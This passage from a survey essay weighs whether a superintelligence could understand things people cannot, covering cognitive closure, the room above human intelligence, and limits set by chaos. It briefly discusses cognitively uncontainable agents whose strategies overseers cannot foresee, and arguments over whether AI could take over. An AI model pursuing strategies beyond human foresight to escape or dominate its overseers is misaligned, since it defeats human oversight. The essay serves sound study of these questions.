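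In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) calls the existence of limits on human understanding a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The same genetic endowment that lets us grow arms and legs prevents us from growing wings, and he expects our mental capacities to be limited in the same way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Boudry and colleagues, drawing on Pinker's work, add an evolutionary reason. Natural selection works strongly against unnecessary abilities, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe at large to have children.

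The first two premises are hard to deny, but the third doesn't follow from them. A mind's structure always rules something out, but it might exclude certain ways of thinking without putting any subject out of reach. Chomsky himself notes that people lack the navigational abilities of ants and bees but can sometimes match their feats with instruments. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, whose construction fixes what they can compute, while human thought may be extensible like a universal computer. This idea is close to Deutsch's universality and open to the same doubts, but it describes a mind with a definite structure and no subjects closed to it.

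Chomsky replies to Deutsch that something can be infinite and still have limits. English, for example, contains infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. This fairly answers the argument that nothing is beyond the reach of science because science can progress forever. But an English speaker can usually express the meaning of a Greek sentence in English, so the example also shows that a limit on form need not limit content.

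Jacob raises a different difficulty with Chomsky's supposition that people have an innate "science-forming faculty", which limits the theories we can come up with much as our language faculty limits the languages a child can acquire. Jacob points out that children acquire language without explicit teaching, whereas people need such teaching to learn a scientific theory, and that science also involves cooperation and public disagreement. Because schools and rival scientists constantly add to what the faculty works with, its limits are much harder to identify.

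Boudry and colleagues test the biological argument on a case where we know the result. They imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that evolution has equipped humans to deal with medium-sized objects moving slowly in weak gravity. The aliens conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum theory unless their biology changes. Human biology has hardly changed since then, yet we worked out both, so an argument of the same form would have led to the wrong conclusion.

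The aliens wrongly assumed that the abilities the human mind starts with limit what it can eventually understand. Their mistake should make us distrust confident predictions of cognitive closure, but it is weaker evidence that people can understand everything, because the examples include only theories that people have worked out and would leave out any that they can't.

### Questions that nobody can ask

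The philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known reply in a 1991 review of McGinn's work. He argued that monkeys understand neither the answers to questions about electrons nor the questions themselves, and are not even slightly baffled. People understand questions about consciousness and free will at least well enough to be puzzled by them. The monkey is therefore no precedent for a creature that can ask a question but cannot grasp its answer. Boudry and colleagues cite a later remark by Dennett that anyone who frames a supposedly unanswerable question has started the inquiry that may answer it.

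McGinn's paper already contained a reply of sorts. The philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of things we have perceived. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he imagines a mind that does work this way. It could watch ice melt and wonder why, but it could never form the concept of an atom, so the physical world would permanently perplex it. Nagel's example of someone with a permanent mental age of nine is less fanciful. Such a person may well ask why the sky is blue but will never follow the whole answer. Being able to ask a question therefore seems to be some evidence that one could understand the answer, but not a guarantee.

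The observation about monkeys also helps Dennett's opponents. If a monkey can be closed to electrons without feeling puzzled, there may be questions that no person can ask. On this view, McGinn may have been wrong to look for closure in a problem that puzzles people, because deep closure would produce no sense of mystery.

This counter-reply is hard to refute or support, because nothing people could observe unaided would show whether such questions exist. A superintelligence might provide some evidence if it kept succeeding at something by a method that talented people could not follow after decades of patient teaching. The method might depend on a concept people cannot form, or its explanation might be too long for anyone to get through.

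### Using a theory without being able to picture it

Another reply accepts that some theories may always bewilder us but denies that this matters much. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish representational closure from psychological closure. People are *representationally closed* to some part of the world if they could never, even in principle, produce a true theory of it. They are *psychologically closed* to a theory if they could never grasp it intuitively, even with the theory in front of them.

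People can reason about a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, though hardly anybody would say they can picture one as they can picture a cube. Each corner of a cube has three coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so a cube has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. A tesseract has one more coordinate and therefore 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. This arithmetic is easy to follow, and mathematicians can also work out the tesseract's symmetries and its shadows in three dimensions.

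Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of arguing for representational closure with evidence that shows, at most, psychological closure. McGinn says that the head spins when we think about how matter could produce experience, but quantum theory has the same effect, and physicists still found it. A feeling of understanding is also a poor guide, since Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy is easy to picture but false. The accusation seems right about the spinning head, but it is less fair to McGinn's argument about introspection, perception and inference, which is that we could never get the theory in the first place.

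Vlerick and Boudry set a higher bar for understanding than the clerk in Searle's room meets by handling Chinese symbols correctly without knowing what they mean. They require a connected web of beliefs that bears on the facts, so that a person who has it can tell when the theory applies and what would count against it. This is enough to follow a result in the ordinary sense, and lacks only the mental picture.

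In *The end of science?*, Boudry and colleagues describe how people extend their reach. Instruments turn ultraviolet light or gravitational waves into something we can see on a screen. Mathematical models let climate scientists reason about a system too complex for anyone to think through unaided. Thousands of physicists collectively understand the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably none understands every detail. Metaphors can also build on one another. Rutherford explained the atom by comparing it to the solar system, and Newton had explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a high mountain. Since people can combine these aids without obvious limit, Boudry and colleagues argue that anyone who calls something a permanent mystery should have to show that no combination will ever help.

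That demand seems fair for McGinn, who says we will never solve a particular mystery. It is less fair for someone who claims only that there is probably something we cannot grasp. Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that they have not shown that the human mind can grasp everything.

Boudry and colleagues also expect that reaching a limit, if there is one, will be more like getting bogged down in a swamp than hitting a wall: each step will be harder than the last, but none will be impossible. Even then, the gap between people and a superintelligence would be qualitative if the next step would take all the world's scientists ten thousand years.

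### Quantum mechanics as a test case

Conitzer offers quantum physics as a theory that may lie near the limits of human comprehension. A simple experiment shows what is and isn't difficult about it. A single photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror from which two routes lead onward. Ordinary mirrors bring the routes together at another half-silvered mirror, and beyond it stand two detectors, A and B. The theory assigns each route to each detector a number called an amplitude. With a suitable arrangement, both routes to A have amplitude ½, while the routes to B have amplitudes ½ and −½. To find the probability that a detector clicks, you add up its amplitudes and square the total:

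- A: (½ + ½)² = 1
- B: (½ − ½)² = 0

So A always clicks and B never does when both routes are open. Blocking one route lets the photon sometimes reach B. The photon hits the obstacle half the time, but otherwise only one amplitude remains for each detector, so the overall probability that B clicks is (½)² = ¼.

A student can learn this calculation in a few minutes, and experiments confirm it. But physicists disagree about what the photon does between the mirrors. Supporters of the many-worlds interpretation, including Deutsch, hold that it takes both routes, in parallel parts of reality that affect each other. In the pilot-wave theory, it takes one route, guided by a wave that travels along both. Others think amplitudes only describe what an observer should expect.

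People can understand each of these accounts, but they have no way to tell which is right because all three predict the same clicks. A superintelligence with the same experimental results might not be able to tell either. This makes quantum mechanics look more like a shortage of evidence than of concepts. A defender of closure could answer that the true account may be one that nobody can form, and that this is why the existing ones seem unsatisfactory. That may be so, but a century of disagreement is weak evidence for it, and McGinn calls an even longer record of failure on the mind-body problem "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

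McGinn doesn't count quantum theory as closed. He mentions in a footnote that some of its more arcane aspects might lie just within the bounds of human intelligibility. Boudry and colleagues argue that either classification would be a problem for believers in closure. If people are closed to the quantum world, closure is compatible with extremely accurate science and is not much of a limit. If they are not, bewilderment is poor evidence of closure elsewhere.

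Physicists' intuitions also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues report that beginners have to trust the mathematics even for trivial results, while an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong before working out why. Physicists can even replace the theory's amplitudes with functions that resemble ordinary probabilities but can be negative, which gives them other ways to get a feel for the same predictions. None of this gives them a picture of what the photon does. They understand the theory as a good mechanic understands an engine, or perhaps as a chess player understands a position.

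People have long disputed whether that is enough. In Newton's theory of gravity, the Sun pulled on the Earth across empty space, an idea Newton himself called so absurd that no competent thinker could believe it. Locke found it inconceivable. Later physicists stopped worrying about it. Chomsky takes this to mean that scientists quietly lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to making theories of it intelligible, and that the original mystery remains. Boudry and colleagues conclude more hopefully from similar history that ideas that once seemed bizarre come to feel natural.

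Neither account quite fits what happened next. In 1915 Einstein replaced Newton's theory with one in which the Sun bends the space and time around it. Changes in gravity spread no faster than light in this theory, so gravity doesn't act instantly at a distance. Newton had been uneasy about a real fault in his theory, and a person found a better one. Someone uneasy about quantum mechanics could hope for the same. Chomsky could reply that curved space-time is no easier to picture than a pull across empty space. That is true, but again people lack only the picture. They have the theory and can explain why each part of it is there.

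### From closure to a qualitative gap

Even if some truths are closed to people, the argument needs two further premises to show that a superintelligence would be far beyond people. The superintelligence must be able to grasp some of those truths, and the ones it can grasp must matter for science, power or ethics.

The first of these fails if everything closed to us is closed to every possible mind, because a superintelligence would then be as ignorant of it as we are. McGinn calls this absolute closure and distinguishes it from relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem. He thinks most closure is only relative, but he leaves the question open for consciousness. He also warns that more intelligence of the usual sort would not help. Our descendants could grow enormous frontal lobes and still be stumped if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection,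 as we do.

This bears directly on machines that learn from human writing, because they get their first concepts from us. Such a system has never looked at a brain, and nearly everything it has read about brains came from people who had. If those people think about brains in the wrong way, the system may too. Conitzer considers a similar possibility. He says an entirely different kind of intelligence might go much further than ours, but perhaps we will not design it, because we are designing something more like ourselves.

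But human text contains more than human concepts. A sea captain's weather log from 1850 records the effects of ocean currents and pressure systems that the captain knew nothing about. A machine that learns to predict the next entry in thousands of such logs may pick up patterns that nobody has a word for. Developers also train their systems by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards whatever works, even if no person would have thought of it. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, formed some concepts that were new to grandmasters. Chomsky thinks a differently structured intelligence might find our mysteries simple and wonder why we cannot solve them.

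Learning from human text seems likely to start a machine off with our concepts without confining it to them. The machine would presumably have blind spots too. Chomsky's argument that abilities come with limits is about organisms, but it seems to apply equally to neural networks, and Fodor's covers every finite mind. But if the machine's blind spots differ from ours, it could still understand things people can't. The first premise is therefore plausible, although nobody knows how much of what is closed to people would be open to a machine.

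The other premise deserves more attention. It is fairly easy to find truths that some or all people cannot grasp. McGinn says that a man born blind cannot form the concept of what it is like to see red, and that none of us can conceive of what a bat experiences when it echolocates. If he is right, closure is real, but it gives bats no power over us. Likewise, a superintelligence might know what it is like to be one, if it is like anything, but that knowledge alone would not put it further ahead in physics or politics.

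Consciousness is a more serious case. A machine that could explain why some systems have experiences might know which animals, and which machines, are able to suffer. People unable to understand that explanation would have to rely on the machine's judgement about a question that affects how they ought to treat billions of creatures. The same knowledge might add little to the machine's power, since anaesthetists already switch consciousness off and on without an agreed theory of what it is.

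One of Conitzer's invented memoirs shows what it would be like if both premises held. Humans who serve ants greatly enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms, release them beside the ants' nests and then spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would hate this if they knew of it, but they could not understand what an anteater farm is, even if somebody tried to tell them afterwards. Humans do understand the farms, which affect which ants get eaten. The biological argument does not show that humans are in the ants' position, but the replies to it do not rule that out either.

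### Options that people would not think of

A weaker claim does not require cognitive closure. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds, and so cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice playing a strong chess program can't foresee every move it might make, but knows it won't knock the board over. In noughts and crosses, no agent, however intelligent, can beat a person who knows the basic strategy.

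An agent is usually uncontainable because it is smarter than the people watching it. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play at least as well as it did by making the same moves. But an agent that is less capable than people overall can also surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about. Being surprised by a machine is therefore not good evidence that it understands more than we do.

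Yudkowsky's stronger version involves facts that the agent knows and people don't. If you asked someone in the eleventh century how to cool a house, they might sensibly propose running river water over nearby surfaces. If you showed them a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they would not know that a gas heats up when compressed and cools when it expands. The machine compresses the gas, lets it give off its heat outdoors, and then lets it expand inside the house. In this sense our century is *strongly* uncontainable for theirs, even though people's brains are the same.

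A page on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI, gives arguments for and against expecting this to happen often with a superintelligence. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated twentieth-century methods, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws that matter. Human psychology also seems full of undiscovered ways to influence people, judging by how surprising the known ones were. But we seem to understand some subjects almost completely. We know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no intelligence, however great, will turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive reagents.

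Strong uncontainability is possible even if a superintelligence understands only somewhat more than people can. The eleventh-century householder lacks some facts about gases and electricity that a good teacher could supply in a few months. Before those lessons, the householder cannot tell an air conditioner from a useless box. A chimpanzee would never understand the machine, however long it was taught. The LessWrong page leaves open whether there are useful subjects that humans could likewise never understand.

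## How much room there is above human intelligence

If human minds are already close to the best that minds can be, a superintelligence could not understand much more than we do, whether or not some truths are closed to us. Conitzer finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently. The argument behind that remark has roughly these steps:

1. Our ancestors' ability to learn and reason rose slowly, over millions of years.
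2. A species needs some minimum of that ability to start a technological civilisation.
3. Culture develops so much faster than genes that a species with the minimum will build a civilisation before evolution can make it much cleverer.
4. So the first species to build one is probably not far above the minimum.
5. Nothing ties that minimum to the highest level that physics allows, so it would be a coincidence if the two were close together.

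Bostrom concludes in his book that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled the niche because we got there first (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). A blog post by Technically Exists (2018) relies on the fifth step to argue that humans are likely well below the theoretical maximum.

The dates complicate the third step. Our species is about 300,000 years old, farming about 12,000 and writing about 5,000, so civilisation did not appear as soon as people could build one. But 300,000 years is only about a twentieth of the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Even if something other than intelligence, such as an unstable climate, delayed farming, evolution had little time to raise our intelligence far above the minimum needed for civilisation.

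The fifth step is weaker when applied to understanding. A defender of universality would say that starting a civilisation takes the ability to create explanations, which is complete as soon as it appears. Just as the row of lights in Rule 110 is a very simple universal computer, people might be the slowest and most forgetful minds that can understand everything. The recency argument is therefore good evidence that other minds could be much faster and more reliable than ours, but it leaves open whether they could understand things we cannot.

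Human brains could also be near a limit that applies only to brains. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes research suggesting that extra neurons, or faster signals between them, would soon run into physical limits, because neurons communicate through noisy chemical exchanges. Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain, and Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* reports that they take more than 100 times as long to cross an elephant's brain as a honeybee's.

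The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks even biology has plenty of room left. He calculates that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, might produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who reports this in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), says it sounds absurd on the face of it. The estimate extrapolates far beyond anyone ever observed.

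Machines aren't bound by the limits of neurons, but they do need energy. According to *Brain Efficiency*, if brains are a million times less efficient than hardware could practically be, machines could keep improving for perhaps two decades after they matched us. If brains are already near the limit, machines would have much less room to improve. Even then, a machine could use more power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

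Alexander suggests a reason why brains might be especially bad at abstract thought. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her computer so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds one out of the game's blocks. It does a couple of operations a second, on a machine capable of billions. Similarly, most people can't multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains do much harder calculations whenever they catch a ball. If human reasoning is like the calculator made of blocks, a machine that reasons directly could be far better at it. Alexander has doubts about this explanation, because people also vary widely in driving skill, which uses abilities that brains evolved for.

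### From the mouse to Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks people underestimate how much room there is above human intelligence because they mostly compare themselves with one another. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he draws a line that has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and continues far to the right. He puts the village idiot and Einstein side by side because their brains have the same design, while a chimpanzee's brain differs much more from both. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

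Yudkowsky gives a genetic argument for his view in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each of which half the population carried. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favour the separate genes strongly. He concludes that nearly everyone must share the same complex mental machinery, and that Einstein's brain can have differed only in small ways from the standard human design.

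Similar designs can perform very differently. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that the fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, though their bodies are nearly identical. It also reports that chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1,300, a casual player's level, to the world champion's 2,800. If the human range were tiny, the programs should have crossed it quickly. The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts a beginner's rating at around 300, the highest human rating at 2,882, and the best possible machine's at around 3,600. On those figures, the human range covers most of the distance from a beginner to the best possible machine.

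AI Impacts explains the variation in human intelligence by harmful mutations, which appear in every generation. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but you learn little from that about how hard the machine would be to improve. Yudkowsky has since accepted that AI took longer than he expected to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's, though he stands by his claim about the room above both.

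The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Yudkowsky compares brain designs and his critics compare performance. But even a single measure can support either view. Slate Star Codex gives the example of the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size predicted from its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold, compared with threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger in points (5, compared with 2).

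A wide range of human intelligence doesn't imply that there is little room above it, and AI Impacts does not try to say how far above us intelligence could go. Yudkowsky extends his line past human intelligence, but drawing it that way is not evidence that intelligence can go further. His more useful point is that the best humans don't show where the limit is, just as the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't show what an ape-like brain could achieve with some changes. No human could have worked out the whole strategy of Go alone and then beaten the world's best players, but the program AlphaGo Zero did so in 2017 after playing against itself for three days.

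### What machines have that brains lack

*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates how much faster than a brain a machine could think. It compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. If a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one firing, then at a billion switches a second it could do the work of a million firings, or 10,000 times the neuron's rate. This is an estimate of what hardware allows, and a real system might need many more steps for each thought.

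A machine mind would not need sleep, and it could make copies of itself that share experiences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds that it could have a larger working memory and that its software would be easy to edit, which would let it change how it thinks.

Working faster, never sleeping and being copied only increase the amount of thinking, so a person could follow each step even if the whole was too long to work through. Shared learning is harder to classify. In a human research team, the geneticist and the ecologist each understand part of a plan and have to explain their parts to each other in words. If copies of a machine could merge what they had learned, one mind would understand the whole plan and might notice connections that no specialist would. Today, developers transfer learning between systems more clumsily, for example by training a new model on records of what earlier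 ones did.

A larger working memory could let a superintelligence understand things people never could, if some ideas only make sense to a mind that holds all their parts at once. People can keep only about four separate items in mind, but they get round this by chunking, or grouping many items into one. A strong chess player sees a castled king and its pawns as a single pattern, where a beginner sees several pieces. Four items may be enough if each can be as complicated as a theory, but nobody knows whether every important idea can be divided into good chunks.

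Self-modification is the most direct way a superintelligence could come to understand things people never could. McGinn argued that bigger brains would not help people if they still formed concepts in the same way. A machine that could change how it forms concepts would not have this problem. But it would first have to find a better way to form them, and it could be able to edit its own mind without knowing which edits would improve it.

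### Brains or culture

People who think there is a lot of room above human intelligence often point to the step from chimpanzees to humans. If a fairly small change in brains took apes from fishing for termites with sticks to landing on the Moon, another such change might take a machine just as far beyond us. But the change in brains may not explain most of that progress.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people dominate the planet mainly because of what they learn from one another. In tests of reasoning about space, quantity and cause, small children do about as well as chimpanzees but learn far better from a demonstration. Even clever adults can be helpless without knowledge passed down from others. In 1861 Burke and Wills starved in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years, partly because the explorers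 did not know how to prepare a local plant safely.

Vinding uses a similar account to argue that the step from chimpanzee to human cannot be repeated. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no technology that each generation improves to having a great deal of it. A larger library or more energy adds to these achievements, but only the first species to make such a step starts with none. Much of this change came after our species appeared, so it also separates us from early humans with brains like ours.

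Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to the suggestion that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says that goldfish don't understand us mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas people can understand the general nature of many kinds of mind. The writer Ramez Naam goes further and notes that if a whole solar system were turned into a computer, people could already calculate how much computing it could do and how long its messages would take to reach other stars. But calculating these things isn't the same as understanding what the computer thinks.

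The step from having no language to having it can happen only once, but there may be other wholly new abilities that we lack and cannot describe, just as no chimpanzee could have described language. Culture also doesn't fully explain what people can do. Chimpanzees that grow up in human homes don't learn algebra, so human brains must be able to absorb culture in a way that chimpanzee brains cannot. If a modest change in the brain made that possible, a different change might make something else possible.

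Machines can also accumulate culture. Language models already start with much of what humanity has written. In its reply to Chollet, MIRI points out that every human child has to learn from scratch, while a machine can copy what another machine knows. Human groups also combine their knowledge inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, although they discussed their moves online and had four young masters advising them. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) objects to comparing AI with an individual person because that leaves out something essential about human intelligence. That may be right, but a society of people would then have to compete with a society of machines.

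If machines get ahead of us mainly through culture, there is some reason to expect a modest gap, because culture spreads by teaching. A machine might be able to teach people any particular part of what it knew, even if it accumulated culture much faster than we do and there was far too much for anyone to learn it all. A lead that came from better brains might not be teachable, so people would be less likely to be able to follow it.

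### Ants, leopards and squirrels

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI system could tell us. She is answering people who dismiss the hope that AI might trade with us by pointing out that we don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, she argues. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, and she guesses that $5 worth of sugar would pay them to clean the floor of a small cafeteria, which is less than a human cleaner would charge.

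Grace admits that ants may lack more than language. They may have too few concepts to understand an offer, or too little memory to keep a promise. She also expects that AI will eventually do everything people can do, whereas ants can still do things we can't. But she thinks two parties can trade without sharing many concepts, and that even being able to communicate "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

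Her subject is trade, but communication matters for understanding too. A machine can explain an idea to a person, answer questions and try again if the person doesn't follow, and no human can do this for an ant. So ants are a poor model for people's position, but the explanation may still fail. In Nagel's example, people with a permanent mental age of nine can talk with a physicist all day and still not learn relativity.

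Another weakness of comparisons with chimpanzees is that humans' dominance over them is a sample of one, as *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes. The paper looks for other cases in which animals of different intelligence live together. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they share forests with, but they don't dominate the leopards, which sometimes eat them.

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so minds can't be ranked and "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they put thousands of acorns, which people cannot do. He also believes that no mind can be best at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. Since every other physical quantity seems to have a limit, he thinks intelligence must have one too,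 and he asks what evidence there is that humans haven't already reached it.

The first point is a good reason to distrust Yudkowsky's line, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence. An athlete who beats another in all ten events of a decathlon is better however you weight the events. Fixed resources force trade-offs, but a machine can have more resources than a brain, or pass a task to a specialised program. A limit can also be far above what people can do. The speed of light is a limit on how fast anything can travel, and it is about 30 million times the speed of a sprinter.

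### Chollet's case against runaway intelligence

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, also denied that general intelligence exists. His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* argues that AI could not far surpass people by rapidly improving itself. In it, he rejects general intelligence partly because of the "no free lunch" theorem, a proof that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems.

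Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's piece that the real world is not a random selection of possible problems, because it contains patterns. He illustrates this with an old rule for predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next flip as

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of heads by adding one to the number of heads and dividing by the number of flips plus two. After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule can learn any fixed bias, so it is more general than always giving heads a 73 percent chance. But if heads and tails alternate, the rule will keep giving about one-half, while a person soon spots the pattern. People are therefore more general than the rule, and something else could be more general than people.

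What Kelly and Chollet wrote about the generality of AI is now out of date. Kelly predicted that AI would consist of many kinds of mind, none of them general-purpose, and Chollet described the systems of his day as specialised in extremely narrow tasks. In July 2025, general-purpose language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. By 2026 a single model could write software, prove new theorems and discuss a medical case. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that the evidence clearly shows it does.

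Kelly also looked for evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially and found none. In 2025 the research group METR reported that the length of software tasks leading models could complete had been doubling about every seven months. This is the sort of evidence Kelly said was missing, though it doesn't measure intelligence in general.

Kelly's point about mixtures of abilities has lasted better. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a system can make surprising mistakes and still have outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show broad ability. Chollet is similarly cautious about ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test he designed. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Chollet says that a system that passes has more than memorised skill, but that passing reveals little about how close it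 is to human intelligence.

Chollet's stronger argument is that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks. He says that science has progressed at a steady rate despite having ever more people and better tools. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow down a single machine. AI research gives Chollet some support, since developers have usually had to multiply computing power to get each further step in performance. The philosopher David Thorstad also doubts that machine intelligence will grow explosively. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he finds that many of Bostrom's examples describe how AI might improve rapidly without giving evidence that it will. These objections are mainly about how fast machine intelligence could grow, so they don't show that its upper limit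 is low.

More recently, Chollet has argued directly for a low ceiling. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and says that increasing it is like "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. If the ratio measures how much a mind learns from its experience, people may well be close to the bound. But a machine that learned no more efficiently than a person could still have far more experience to learn from and far more memory to keep it in.

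## Limits that problems set on any intelligence

A machine can do only as well as its task allows, however much memory and experience it has. Even a superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a child who knows the basic strategy.

Chance can leave just as little room for greater intelligence to help. If a bent coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, someone who always guesses heads will be right 60 percent of the time. Someone who guesses heads on a random 60 percent of flips, and tails on the rest, will be right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A cleverer guesser can gain at most those eight percentage points. Doing better would take new information, such as film of the coin leaving the thumb on each flip.

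In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) describe the two ways a much better mind might perform only slightly better than people. A task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, or so hard that it has a "low ceiling", meaning no mind can do it very well. They focus on low ceilings and assume a mind that must obey the laws of physics but can have any amount of computing power and memory.

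### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. Nothing about the future would be uncertain to it. Heninger and Johnson answer that a real intellect would have to start from approximate measurements, and that in a chaotic system even tiny errors grow exponentially. If forecasters begin with an error *d*<sub>0</sub>, the error after time *t* is roughly

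*d*(*t*) = *d*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>λ*t*</sup>,

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches some size *D*, it lasts for a time

*T* = (1/λ) ln(*D*/*d*<sub>0</sub>).

Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days to the forecast, because the forecast's length grows with the logarithm of the measurement's precision.

Suppose that errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. Forecasters can measure today's temperature to within 0.01 degrees, and they consider a forecast useless once it is 10 degrees out. Ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days. Each thousandfold improvement in the thermometers' precision would allow about ten more doublings, or another 20 days. To see an extra year ahead, forecasters would have to measure about 10<sup>55</sup>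 times more precisely. For comparison, the observable universe is about 10<sup>42</sup> times as wide as a proton.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict than this example, because small disturbances in it grow faster than large ones. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, weather simulations did worse than a guess based on the local climate. A superintelligence could improve the simulations and get more information from each measurement. But quantum effects make some uncertainty about atoms unavoidable, and chaos can quickly amplify it until it affects things we can see.

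Some features of a chaotic system can still be predicted. Nobody can say whether it will snow in Oslo on a particular day in 2040, but January there will almost certainly be colder than July. A superintelligence might find similar patterns that people have missed. But in some chaotic systems even the averages drift unpredictably, and no amount of thinking can recover information that the chaos has destroyed.

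### Planning years ahead

Chaos also reduces the value of long-range plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that extra intelligence helps most with work that people can judge on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. They expect it to help much less with strategies that unfold over years and involve many people. Forecasting further ahead at first takes more skill and data, but eventually the future becomes so uncertain that the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb.

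Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs all of the other. Though most people would expect the second firm to win eventually, Barak and Edelman think having AI in charge would give it only a small advantage, because the human executive can use AI for everything except long-range strategy.

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and members of parliament about 0.7. Yet the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

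This is weak evidence about superintelligence. The scores may reflect how people get to the top more than what would make them good at the job. None of the men had nearly as large a lead over his rivals as a superintelligence would have.

One reader of the essay objects that an AI system needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does. Another points out that scientists also make long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about three-dimensional shapes, and it was far from obvious that his outline would work until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. This suggests that the real obstacle is a situation that changes during the plan, as a market does, rather than the plan's length. A theorem stays the same even if mathematicians work on it for twenty years.

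A good planner can also avoid depending on forecasts. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence would choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable events. For example, an airline that cannot predict next year's fuel price can agree on a fixed price now. The commenter adds that even if a superintelligence would not know everything, it does not follow that it would have little room to outdo people.

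### Forecasting contests between people and machines

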